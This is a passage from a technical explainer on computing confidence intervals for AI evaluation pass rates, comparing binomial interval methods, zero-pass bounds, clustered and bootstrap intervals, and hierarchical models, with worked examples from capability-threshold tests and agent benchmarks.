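The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true pass rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is and however many trials are run, provided that the trials are independent and share one pass rate. Because the number of passes is a whole number, the method usually cannot make the risk of error exactly 2.5% at each end, so it keeps the risk below that level. This makes the interval wider, and its coverage is often well above 95%.

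The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the pass rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The prior here is the beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, which favors no particular direction and gives somewhat more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. After x passes in n trials, the updated distribution is

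Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½),

and the interval contains its middle 95%. For Claude Opus 4, this is Beta(15.5, 31.5), and the interval runs from 20.4% to 46.9%. The updated distribution puts a probability of only 2.1% on true pass rates below 20%.

A Bayesian can say that, given the prior, the true pass rate has a 95% probability of being in the Jeffreys interval. The other three methods do not allow this statement. The prior does not guarantee that the interval will contain the true pass rate in 95% of repeated evaluations, but the interval's coverage is close to 95% for most pass rates. Its limits are always inside those of the Clopper-Pearson interval.

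### Whether the Claude models crossed 20%

The same calculations for Claude Sonnet 4 give wider intervals because there were fewer trials:

| 95% interval | Claude Opus 4, 15 of 46 (32.6%) | Claude Sonnet 4, 8 of 29 (27.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 19.1% to 46.2% | 11.3% to 43.9% |
| Wilson | **20.9% to 47.0%** | 14.7% to 45.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 19.5% to 48.0% | 12.7% to 47.2% |
| Jeffreys | **20.4% to 46.9%** | 14.0% to 45.4% |

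The two intervals in bold, Wilson and Jeffreys, are entirely above the 20% threshold. An evaluator who requires the whole interval to be above the threshold would therefore conclude that Claude Opus 4 had crossed it if they used either of these methods, but not if they used Wald or Clopper-Pearson. The four lower limits are within two percentage points of each other, and one more pass would have put them all above 20%.

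For Claude Sonnet 4, every interval includes the 20% threshold. A model with a true pass rate of 20% would pass at least 8 of 29 trials about 21% of the time, so Sonnet 4's result is weak evidence that its true rate is higher. Anthropic nevertheless said both models had crossed the threshold, because its rule compared only the observed score with 20%.

With one-sided 95% lower bounds, every method would have led to the same conclusion about each model. The four bounds for Claude Opus 4 range from 21.2% to 22.5%, all above the threshold, and those for Claude Sonnet 4 are all below it.

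The choice between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson also makes no difference to whether the test can rule the capability out, which was the purpose Anthropic gave for it. Ruling it out requires an upper limit below 20%, and the upper limits for both models are above 40%. The intervals for both models therefore support Anthropic's conclusion that the test was saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to be useful, and was no longer valid for ruling the capability out. The choice of method matters only for the stronger claim that Claude Opus 4's true pass rate exceeds 20%.

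### When every trial fails

Ruling out a capability often means interpreting a score of zero. The exact upper bound is easy to calculate in this case. If the true pass rate is p, the chance that all n trials fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 10 failures in 10 trials, the bound is 25.9%, which does not rule out a true pass rate of 20%. After 30 failures in 30 trials, the bound is 9.5%.

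The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 2.996/n.

| Trials, all failed | Exact one-sided 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

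The shortcut always gives a slightly higher bound than the exact formula, so it is conservative. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. The paper warned them against taking a series with no deaths or complications to mean that none could happen. The same warning applies to an AI developer whose model has failed every trial. The shortcut gives a one-sided bound; the upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 3.7/n.

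For a score of zero, the exact bound is safer than the approximate ones. After 10 failures, the one-sided Jeffreys bound is 17.1% and the one-sided Wilson bound is 21.3%, both below the exact 25.9%. A model with a true pass rate of 20% has a 10.7% chance of failing all 10 trials, which would lead an evaluator using the Jeffreys bound to wrongly conclude that its pass rate was below 20%. This risk is about twice the intended 5%. The Wilson bound can also be too low, which would happen 8.3% of the time at a true pass rate of 22%.

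A Bayesian bound also depends heavily on the prior when there are no passes. Replacing the Jeffreys prior with a uniform one, which treats every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, raises the bound after 10 failures from 17.1% to 23.8%. Statisticians call both priors noninformative, meaning they are supposed to add little information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that these priors can give conflicting advice, and recommends an informative prior that uses all the available information. An informative prior might suit a developer's own forecasts, since the developer knows how earlier models did on the task. It's harder to justify for a threshold that others must check, because a developer and an outside evaluator could choose different priors and reach different verdicts on the same ten failures.

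Combining upper bounds is also misleading. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that the rule of three becomes more pessimistic than its stated 5% level when people combine the resulting probabilities. Suppose a model fails all 30 trials of each of five tasks, and the evaluator wants to know the chance that it would pass at least one if it tried each task once more. Combining five separate bounds of 9.5% gives 39%. But the evaluator can group the trials into 30 rounds, each with one attempt at each task, and no round contained a pass. Applying the exact formula to these rounds gives an upper bound of 9.5%.

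### How often each interval contains the true pass rate

In the most thorough comparison of these methods, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated coverage directly from the binomial distribution. They found that the Wald interval's coverage was often too low and changed erratically:

| True pass rate | Trials | Coverage of the 95% Wald interval |
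|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 95.1% |
| 50% | 40 | 91.9% |
| 20% | 30 | 94.6% |
| 20% | 98 | 92.8% |
| 10.6% | 100 | 95.2% |
| 10.7% | 100 | 91.1% |
| 0.5% | 591 | 94.5% |
| 0.5% | 592 | 79.2% |

In the last two rows, one more trial reduces coverage by 15 points. After one pass in 591 trials, the upper limit of the Wald interval is just above the true pass rate of 0.5%, so the interval contains that rate. With one pass in 592 trials, the limit drops just below 0.5% and the interval misses the true rate. A model with this pass rate passes exactly one of 592 trials about 15% of the time, which accounts for the drop in coverage.

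Textbooks give simple conditions for avoiding such failures, for example that n × p and n × (1 − p) should both be at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues collected these conditions from 11 popular textbooks and found them unreliable. With 40 trials and a true pass rate of 50%, both products are 20, but coverage is only 91.9%.

The same calculation for Anthropic's test shows which errors each method makes. Suppose the model's true pass rate is exactly 20% and the evaluator runs 46 trials:

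| Interval | Entirely below 20% after | Chance | Entirely above 20% after | Chance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 5 or fewer passes | 8.0% | 16 or more passes | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| Wilson | 3 or fewer | 1.1% | 15 or more | 3.0% | 95.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 3 or fewer | 1.1% | 16 or more | 1.4% | 97.5% |
| Jeffreys | 4 or fewer | 3.3% | 15 or more | 3.0% | 93.6% |

The Wald interval errs mostly by setting the upper limit too low, which is the error that matters for safety. An unlucky low score also shrinks the estimated standard error, so the upper limit falls too far. An evaluator using it would wrongly rule out a true pass rate of 20% in 8.0% of evaluations, about three times the intended 2.5%. Claude Opus 4's result was on the high side, where the Wald interval is cautious.

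The table also shows why the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson methods give different results for Claude Opus 4. With 46 trials, the evaluator can require either 15 passes, for a 3.0% risk of wrongly finding that the model exceeds 20%, or 16 passes, for a 1.4% risk. No cutoff gives exactly the 2.5% target. The Wilson method allows a risk slightly above the target and Clopper-Pearson never does, so their results can differ without either being calculated incorrectly.

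Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials, because they consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. For more than 40 trials, they suggest the Agresti-Coull interval as the simplest option. In its usual 95% form, the evaluator adds two passes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. Claude Opus 4's 15 passes in 46 trials become 17 in 50, which gives an interval of 20.9% to 47.1%, almost the same as Wilson's.

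Their advice is for two-sided intervals. They note that the lopsided shape of the binomial distribution can cause larger errors in one-sided intervals, as it does for the Jeffreys and Wilson bounds after 10 failures. A reasonable approach would be to report scores with Wilson or Jeffreys intervals, and to use Clopper-Pearson when a claim about a threshold needs a guaranteed limit on the risk of error.

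### Small and large evaluations

In *Don't Use the CLT [central limit theorem] in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the methods in simulations of small AI evaluations. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and they repeated the experiment five times. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. In small samples, intervals from a simple bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to estimate how much the score varies, also contained the true rate much less often than stated.

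Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior had coverage close to 95% at every size. The Bayesian interval did well partly because its prior matched the distribution from which the simulation drew the true rates. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the Wald intervals. But these figures are averages over many true rates, so coverage could still be poor near the rate a threshold specifies.

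The Wald interval did far worse in another simulation, reported in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026). They based the simulation on three models' results on DigiWorld, their benchmark in which AI agents operate 15 simulated Android apps. With three trials of a task in one configuration of an app, the Wald interval contained the true pass rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it about 95% of the time. D'Oro and colleagues use a separate resampling method for scores over the whole benchmark.

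The 25% comes almost entirely from intervals with no width. In the DigiWorld results, the models failed every trial in about 68% of configurations and passed every trial in about 32%. D'Oro and colleagues assumed that the true pass rates were less extreme than these results and drew them from the Jeffreys distribution. A configuration with three failures, for example, had an average true pass rate of 12.5%. Under that assumption, about 74% of new sets of three trials are again all failures or all passes. For those sets, the Wald interval shrinks to a single point, 0% or 100%, and misses the true rate.

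The simulation assumes that every configuration has a true pass rate above 0%, so it probably exaggerates how often the Wald interval fails on the real benchmark. If a model could never succeed in some configurations, its true pass rate there would be 0%, and a Wald interval of 0% to 0% would be correct. But three failures are too few to tell whether success is impossible or just uncommon, and the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to 56%, reflects that uncertainty.

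The Wilson interval's 95% coverage is also an average over tasks with different true pass rates. If a model's true pass rate on a task is 5%, the 95% Wilson interval from three trials contains that rate only 86% of the time, because even one pass raises the lower limit to 6.1%.

In large evaluations, the simpler Wald formula is often good enough. If a model passed 326 of 1,000 independent trials, the Wald interval runs from 29.7% to 35.5% and the Wilson interval from 29.8% to 35.6%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal approximations work well with thousands of results, but argue that evaluators should still prefer the better methods because they are just as easy to use, do no worse in large samples, and don't require deciding whether a sample is large enough. They don't give a fixed minimum because it would depend on the context. The drop in coverage at 592 trials supports them, as even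 several hundred trials can be too few when passes are rare.

The Wald formula's one advantage is that an evaluator can apply it to any estimate with a known standard error, including a weighted average over many tasks. The other three methods need a single count of passes from independent trials with the same pass rate, which a suite of tasks that differ in difficulty does not provide.

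## Computing an interval for trials nested in tasks and groups

An interval for a whole suite has to allow for differences between tasks as well as chance within each task.

Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues (2026), in *EpiBench*, tested AI agents on 106 problems in analyzing epigenomic data, which show how cells control which genes are active. Each agent tried every problem three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in a coding program called Pi, passed 143 of 318 trials, or 45.0%. Three different 95% intervals fit that score:

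| Calculation | Interval |
|---|---|
| Treats all 318 trials as independent | 39.5% to 50.4% |
| For the wider class of such problems | 36.3% to 53.7% |
| For exactly these 106 problems | 42.1% to 47.9% |

Muralidharan and colleagues published the interval for the population pass rate, the pass rate on the wider class of tasks. An interval that treats the trials as independent is too narrow for that rate and too wide for the pass rate on the fixed suite.

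### The variance of a mean pass rate

The earlier variance formula applies to M randomly drawn tasks with N trials each. Here v is the variance of the true pass rates across tasks, and q is the chance variance of a single trial, averaged over tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu derive the formula by adding up covariances. The covariance of two outcomes measures how far they move together, and the variance of a sum is the total covariance over every ordered pair of trials, including each trial paired with itself:

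- A trial paired with itself contributes its own variance, v + q. There are NM of these pairs.
- Two different trials of one task contribute v, because they share the same true pass rate but are otherwise independent. There are NM(N − 1) of these pairs.
- Trials of two different tasks contribute nothing, because the evaluator drew the tasks independently.

The mean is the sum divided by NM, so its variance is the total divided by (NM)²:

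[NM(v + q) + NM(N − 1)v] / (NM)² = v / M + q / (NM).

Only the second term applies to the fixed-suite pass rate.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The total variance of one trial, v + q, always equals p(1 − p), where p is the population pass rate. The intraclass correlation r is the share of that variance that lies between tasks:

r = v / (v + q).

It is also the correlation between two trials of the same task. It is 0 if the model has the same pass rate on every task, and 1 if the model always passes some tasks and never passes the others. Putting r into the variance formula gives

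p(1 − p) / (NM) × [1 + (N − 1)r].

The part before the brackets is the variance for NM independent trials. The part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which nesting multiplies that variance. Nesting therefore multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect.

To estimate r, the evaluator first estimates q by averaging p̂(1 − p̂) × N/(N − 1) over the tasks, where p̂ is a task's observed pass rate. The variance of the observed pass rates is larger than v because it also includes chance variation within each task, so the evaluator subtracts q/N from it to estimate v.

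GPT-5.5 passed 36 of the EpiBench problems three times, 13 twice, 9 once and 48 never. These counts give q = 0.069, v = 0.180 and r = 0.72, so the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.72, or about 2.4. Its 318 trials therefore estimate the population pass rate about as precisely as 130 independent trials would.

Two models with the same score can have different correlations between attempts at the same problem. Claude Opus 4.8 Max and GPT-5.4, both running in Pi, each passed 124 of 318 trials (39.0%). Claude passed 35 problems on all three attempts, and GPT-5.4 passed 23. Claude's correlation is therefore higher (0.82 versus 0.58), and its published interval is wider (30.2% to 47.8%, versus 31.0% to 47.0%). Across all 16 combinations of model and software in EpiBench, the correlation ranges from 0.47 to 0.82.

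The design effect grows with N, so treating trials as independent is a worse mistake when there are more trials per task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 trials of each of 20 tasks and obtained a mean pass rate of 48.25%. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points when they kept the task structure and 2.5 points when they pooled all 400 trials. The pooled standard error kept shrinking with more trials of the same tasks.

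### The 42-problem score

Claude Opus 4 passed 166 of 420 trials (39.5%) on Anthropic's 42 software problems. If the trials were independent, the standard error would be 2.4 percentage points and the 95% interval would run from 34.8% to 44.2%, well below the 50% threshold.

Anthropic did not publish the results for each problem, so an outsider cannot calculate the correlation and has to use one from another test. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on office tasks in simulated email, calendar, document and chat services. It reported an intraclass correlation of 0.48 from a pilot in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 40 tasks 30 times each.

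With r = 0.48 and 10 trials per problem, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.48 = 5.32, so the 420 trials are equivalent to about 79 independent trials. The standard error rises to 5.5 points, and the population interval is 28.7% to 50.3%. For the fixed suite, the variance is p(1 − p)(1 − r)/420, which gives a standard error of 1.7 points and an interval of 36.2% to 42.9%.

Other correlations would give these intervals:

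| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Population interval | Fixed-suite interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 34.8% to 44.2% | 34.8% to 44.2% |
| 0.20 | 2.80 | 31.7% to 47.3% | 35.3% to 43.7% |
| **0.48** | **5.32** | **28.7% to 50.3%** | **36.2% to 42.9%** |
| 0.58 | 6.22 | 27.9% to 51.2% | 36.5% to 42.6% |
| 0.72 | 7.48 | 26.7% to 52.3% | 37.0% to 42.0% |
| 1 | 10.00 | 24.7% to 54.3% | 39.5% to 39.5% |

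The score is 10.5 points below the 50% threshold. The population interval reaches the threshold when 1.96 standard errors equal that gap, which happens at a design effect of 5.02 and a correlation of about 0.45. The borrowed correlation is only slightly higher, and it comes from a different model doing a different kind of work.

Other evidence suggests that the true correlation could be higher. Li and colleagues do not specify whether their 0.48 refers to raw scores or to passes, but they also report a reliability of 0.933 for task success averaged over 10 trials in the pilot. Reliability here is v / (v + q/10), the share of the variance in task averages that reflects real differences between tasks, and solving for the correlation gives about 0.58. All 16 EpiBench correlations are also above 0.45. However, Anthropic selected its 42 problems to be hard, and a suite of similarly difficult problems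 may have less variance between tasks. The correlation could be estimated directly if Anthropic provided the pass count for each problem.

Claude Sonnet 4's score of 36.7% is farther from 50%. With the same borrowed correlation, its population interval runs from 26.0% to 47.3%, and the interval would reach 50% only if the correlation exceeded about 0.82.

### A t interval on the task pass rates

An evaluator with the results for each task doesn't need to know the correlation. The observed task pass rates vary both because the tasks differ and because each has a limited number of trials, so their variance already contains both terms of the formula. With the same number of trials for every task, the calculation has four steps:

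1. Calculate each task's pass rate p̂ᵢ and the average of these rates, p̄.
2. Calculate the sample variance s² = Σ(p̂ᵢ − p̄)² / (M − 1).
3. Divide s by √M to get the standard error.
4. Take p̄ ± t × s/√M, where t is the 97.5% point of Student's t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom.

Student's t distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution, which allows for the error in estimating s from a limited number of tasks. For GPT-5.5 on EpiBench, s is 0.451, the standard error is 4.4 points and t is 1.98, which reproduces the published interval of 36.3% to 53.7%. For 42 tasks, t is 2.02. Using 2.02 instead of 1.96 for Claude Opus 4 would widen the interval computed with the borrowed correlation to 28.4% to 50.6%. The interval would reach 50% at a correlation of 0.41 instead of 0.45.

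The fixed-suite interval uses only the variation within tasks. Its standard error is

(1/M) × √(Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) / (N − 1)).

For GPT-5.5 this is 1.5 points, which gives the interval of 42.1% to 47.9%. The formula needs at least two trials per task, because a single trial can't show how much the outcome varies between attempts. The population interval can be computed even with one trial per task.

A pass rate computed from many trials can still depend on very few tasks. Ten EpiBench problems used ChIP-seq, a method for finding where proteins attach to DNA. Muralidharan and colleagues pooled the results of all 16 configurations on these problems and found 147 passes in 480 trials (30.6%). Treating the trials as independent would give an interval of 26.5% to 34.7%. The published interval, calculated over the ten problems, is 9.1% to 52.2%.

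### Clustered standard errors

A cluster is a set of results that may be correlated, such as all the trials of one task. The clustered standard error adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each cluster before squaring them:

SE = (1/K) × √(Σ over clusters of (Σ within cluster of (x − p̄))²),

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and K is the total number of trials. The usual formula squares each trial's deviation separately, so it ignores any tendency for the trials of a task to deviate in the same direction. Adding them up first keeps that information. Miller recommended clustered standard errors for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

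The invented suite of four tasks had five trials per task and a mean pass rate of 45%, or 2.25 expected passes per task. Task A had five passes, a deviation of +2.75. The deviations for tasks B, C and D are +0.75, −1.25 and −2.25. The squared deviations add up to 14.75, so the standard error is √14.75 / 20 = 0.192, or 19.2 points. The four-step method gives 22.2 points because it divides by M − 1 rather than M. Statistical software often applies this kind of correction automatically.

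The formula is more useful when clusters are larger than tasks or differ in size. To cluster by codebase, the evaluator adds up the deviations over all tasks from each codebase, which gives +3.5 and −3.5 in the invented suite. If tasks have unequal numbers of trials, the formula applies to the pooled pass rate rather than the average of the task pass rates.

Clustered standard errors also work in a regression. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, ran 16 model configurations on 15 tasks, such as cleaning public-transport timetables, under three conditions. They used a regression with standard errors clustered by task to estimate the benefit of a live workspace, where a model could run its code and fix mistakes. Across all 16 configurations, the workspace raised the chance of success by 32 percentage points, with an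 interval of 20 to 43. The study had 3,600 attempts, but the researchers used a t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of tasks.

### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling whole tasks instead of using a formula. Li and colleagues used it for every interval in ClawsBench:

1. Calculate the pass rate of each task over its trials.
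2. Draw M tasks at random with replacement from the M tasks in the suite, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the pass rates of the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, 10,000 in this case, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages.

When an evaluator draws a task, they include all its trials. Drawing individual trials from the whole pool instead would give roughly the same interval as assuming the trials are independent, however many times the evaluator repeated the draw.

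Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 63% of its trials on 20 ClawsBench tasks, with five trials per task. The cluster bootstrap interval runs from 42% to 82%. Treating the 100 trials as independent would give about 54% to 72%, less than half the width.

García-Carrasco and colleagues also used the cluster bootstrap, and found that its intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals computed over individual attempts, such as Wilson intervals. For example, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 passed 60 of 75 attempts (80.0%). Its Wilson interval would run from 69.6% to 87.5%, while its cluster bootstrap interval runs from 62.7% to 93.3%.

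For a plain average, the t interval is simpler and usually a little safer. The bootstrap divides by M rather than M − 1 and ignores the error in estimating the variance, so with 15 tasks its intervals are typically about 12% narrower than t intervals. However, the bootstrap works for almost any score, because an evaluator can calculate pass@k, a majority score or a weighted average for each resampled set of tasks without deriving a new variance formula.

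### Groups of tasks

All these methods assume that tasks are independent, which is doubtful when they come in groups. Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that some types of failure recur across related EpiBench problems, so the overall score partly reflects repeated tests of the same decisions. An interval computed by treating the 106 problems as independent is therefore too narrow for the wider class of such work.

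Milletarì and Kundu point out that the same derivation applies again one level up, with groups in place of tasks. If the suite has G groups of m tasks each, the variance of the mean pass rate is

u / G + v / (Gm) + q / (GmN),

where u is the variance between groups and v is now the variance between tasks within a group. Only more groups can reduce the term with u. Let r still be the correlation between two trials of one task, and let g be the correlation between trials of two different tasks in the same group. The design effect becomes

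1 + (N − 1)r + N(m − 1)g.

Suppose Anthropic's 42 problems came from seven projects with six problems each, and g was 0.1. With 10 trials per problem, N(m − 1) is 50, so the last term adds 5.0 to the earlier design effect of 5.32. The population interval for Claude Opus 4 would widen from 28.7%–50.3% to 24.5%–54.5%, before allowing for the small number of projects. The seven projects and the value of g are invented, but they show that a weak resemblance within groups can add as much to the design effect as the strong resemblance between trials of a task.

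### The multi-level bootstrap

A multi-level bootstrap resamples at several levels of the data, and the evaluator has to decide which. D'Oro and colleagues designed one for DigiWorld. Each of its 15 simulated apps has a number of scenarios, which are task templates such as sending money to a contact. A scenario can appear in many configurations, which differ in the data stored in the app, its visual theme and the starting screen, and the model makes several attempts at each configuration. One round of the bootstrap works as follows:

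1. Within each app, draw scenarios with replacement.
2. Within each drawn scenario, resample each feature that varies between configurations, such as data or theme, separately.
3. Within each configuration, resample the trials.
4. Calculate each app's pass rate and average over the 15 apps, with equal weights.

After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. D'Oro and colleagues never resample the apps, because they chose the 15 deliberately rather than at random. Their interval therefore applies to new scenarios in these apps, not to other apps.

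They tested the method in a simulation with success rates and noise based on the DigiWorld results, adding one level of resampling at a time:

| Levels resampled | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Trials | 17% |
| Trials and configurations | 56% |
| Trials, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

If the errors are roughly normal, the interval with 17% coverage was about nine times too narrow, and the one with 56% coverage was about two and a half times too narrow. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of scenarios and configurations. DigiWorld has 387 scenarios, or about 26 per app, so the full method may do worse on suites with only a few tasks per group.

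Whether to resample a level depends on the target quantity. If the threshold concerns exactly the items tested at that level, the evaluator should hold them fixed. If the items stand in for others like them, the evaluator should resample them. For trials in tasks in groups, this gives three main options:

| Target | Draw with replacement | Hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| These tasks only | Trials within each task | Tasks and groups |
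| Other tasks from the same groups | Tasks within each group | Groups |
| Tasks from other groups | Whole groups | Nothing |

In the last two rows, each drawn task or group can keep all its results. Resampling the trials again within each drawn task, as D'Oro and colleagues do, counts part of the chance variation twice, because a task's observed pass rate already includes it. This makes the interval too wide, which is at least a cautious error. The effect is small when tasks differ a lot. With 10 trials per task, the interval widens by about 4% if the correlation is 0.48 and by about 38% if it is zero.

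For a fixed suite, resampling trials within each task makes the interval too narrow. The bootstrap divides by N where the unbiased variance formula divides by N − 1, so with three trials per task its standard error is about 18% too small. With one trial per task, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width.

### Resampling whole runs

Some evaluators calculate one pass rate for each run through the suite and resample those rates. Sun and Hansen (2026) did this in *BC-Bench* for 101 tasks in AL, the programming language of Microsoft's business software Business Central. They ran each configuration five times and bootstrapped the five pass rates. Claude Opus 4.6 with GitHub Copilot averaged 65.1% on bug fixing, with a 95% interval of 62.6% to 67.6%.

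Sun and Hansen describe the interval as reflecting run-to-run variability on a fixed set of tasks, so it applies to the fixed-suite pass rate, not the population pass rate.

The published figures are also enough to estimate the width of the population interval. The model fixed 51 of the 101 bugs in all five runs, so 255 of its 329 passes came from those tasks and 74 from the other 50. Regardless of how those 74 passes were distributed, a t interval on the task pass rates would extend 7.1 to 8.8 points on either side of the score, compared with 2.5 points for the published interval.

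Five values are also too few for a reliable bootstrap. If run pass rates are normally distributed, a simple bootstrap of five of them gives a "95%" interval that contains the true value only about 85% of the time. Sun and Hansen used a version that corrects for bias and skew, but this cannot fully make up for having so few values. The within-task formula for the fixed suite uses all 505 trial results, so it gives a more stable estimate of the same uncertainty.

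### Too few tasks or groups

With few clusters, the estimated variance can be far from the true one, so the t multiplier has to be large. The invented suite has four tasks, a standard error of 22 points and a t multiplier of 3.18, which gives an interval of −26% to 116%, a range that includes every possible pass rate. An evaluator who wanted to generalize to other codebases would have only two clusters and a multiplier of 12.7, giving a margin of more than 400 percentage points.

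Real results can be almost as uninformative. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 146 problems in analyzing data about where genes are active in a tissue. In the normalization category, which covers making measurements from different cells comparable, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.9%, with an interval of 16.8% to 100%. The published scores are consistent with the category having only seven problems. Across all 146 problems, the same model's interval was 31.3% to 45.4%.

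The t multiplier is exact only if the task pass rates are normally distributed, and they often cluster near 0% and 100%. In its best ClawsBench condition using the OpenClaw software, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 22 of the 44 tasks in at least 60% of trials and never passed 16. In the extreme case, a model always passes some tasks and never passes the others. The number of tasks passed then follows the binomial distribution, which makes it possible to calculate coverage exactly:

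| Tasks | t multiplier | Population pass rate 40%, multiplier 1.96 | Population pass rate 40%, t multiplier | Population pass rate 10%, t multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 83.5% | 91.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 89.9% | 94.1% | 65.0% |
| 15 | 2.14 | 93.9% | 96.4% | 79.2% |
| 42 | 2.02 | 93.7% | 96.1% | 92.5% |

For a population pass rate of 40%, the t multiplier brings coverage close to 95% with as few as 10 tasks, but for a rate of 10%, coverage is only 79% even with 15 tasks. The main reason is that a small suite may contain no task that the model can do. With 15 tasks this happens 21% of the time, and the interval then contains only 0%.

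The cluster bootstrap fails in the same way, since resampling tasks that all have a pass rate of 0% can only give 0%. Without instructions for using the office software, Claude Opus 4.6 passed none of its trials on the 20 ClawsBench tasks scored for task success, and the published interval is 0% to 0%. A safer upper bound comes from counting each task as one trial, which is successful if any of its attempts passed. With zero successes in 20 tasks, the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%, on the chance of at least one pass. The population pass rate cannot be higher than that chance, so the same bound applies to it. Treating the 100 trials as independent would give a bound of 3.0%.

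Scores near 100% have the same problem. In the data-engineering study, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 passed 74 of 75 attempts, and its cluster bootstrap interval was 96.0% to 100%. That is narrower than the Wilson interval for 75 independent attempts, 92.8% to 99.8%, even though repeated attempts at 15 tasks provide less information. The bootstrap interval is narrow because only one task had a failure, so the results barely varied between tasks.

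The wild cluster bootstrap is another remedy for small numbers of clusters. It tests one possible population pass rate at a time, such as 50%:

1. Subtract 50% from each task's pass rate.
2. Keep or reverse the sign of each difference at random, with equal probability. If the clusters are groups, reverse all the tasks in a group together.
3. Divide the average difference by its clustered standard error.
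4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the result is at least as far from zero as the one from the real data.

If this happens in 5% of cases or fewer, the evaluator rejects 50% as the population pass rate. The interval contains every pass rate that the test does not reject. Sun and Hansen compared pairs of configurations with a closely related test, which reverses the signs of the differences between the two configurations' results on each task.

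This method needs at least six clusters to reject a null hypothesis at the 5% level. Five clusters allow only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, and two of these, the observed signs and their exact reverse, always count as at least as extreme as the observed data. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/32, or 6.25%. The method works best when the differences are roughly symmetrical around zero, and it cannot fix the interval for a suite with no passes.

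The number of clusters needed depends on the pass rate and on how evenly the tasks are divided among the clusters. Econometricians often put the minimum for standard methods somewhere between 20 and 50, but the table shows that 10 can be adequate for middling pass rates and 42 slightly too few for low ones. Unequal groups reduce the effective number of clusters, so a suite with 12 codebases has far fewer than 12 effective clusters if half the tasks come from one of them. García-Carrasco and colleagues call their intervals for 15 tasks approximate and interpret them as describing those tasks rather than data engineering in general. When a suite has only three or four groups, the evaluator can hold the groups fixed, resample the tasks within them and limit the claim to those groups.

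## Fitting a hierarchical model to the results

The t interval and the cluster bootstrap use each task's observed pass rate directly. An evaluator can instead fit a hierarchical model with one layer each for groups, tasks and trials. Fitting all the layers together lets the results on one task also inform the estimates for similar tasks.

### A logistic model with task and group effects

The usual version works with log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, so the evaluator can add effects without ever predicting a pass rate below 0% or above 100%. The log-odds of a pass rate p are

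logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A pass rate of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 27% becomes −1. For task i in group g, the model is

- passes on task i ~ Binomial(Nᵢ, pᵢ)
- logit(pᵢ) = μ + u_g + eᵢ
- u_g ~ Normal(0, σ_group²)
- eᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ_task²)

where ~ means "follows the distribution", Nᵢ is the number of trials and μ is the AI model's ability. The terms u_g and eᵢ are random effects, which make a group or a task easier or harder than usual. The evaluator treats them as draws from a wider population and estimates how much they vary. Statisticians call this a generalized linear mixed model, because it mixes random effects with fixed quantities such as μ. If several AI models take the same suite, each can have its own μ while they share the task effects.

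The ability μ gives the pass rate on a typical task, which usually differs from the population pass rate. Suppose μ is −1 and the group and task effects together have a standard deviation of 3. The typical task then has a pass rate of 27%, but the average over all tasks is 39%, because the easy tasks raise the average more than the hard ones lower it. An evaluator who converted μ directly to a percentage would wrongly conclude that the population pass rate is below a threshold of 30%. A standard deviation of 3 is realistic for tests of AI agents, since it corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.54. The typical and average pass rates are certain to fall on the same side of a threshold only if that threshold is 50%.

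### How partial pooling changes a task's estimate

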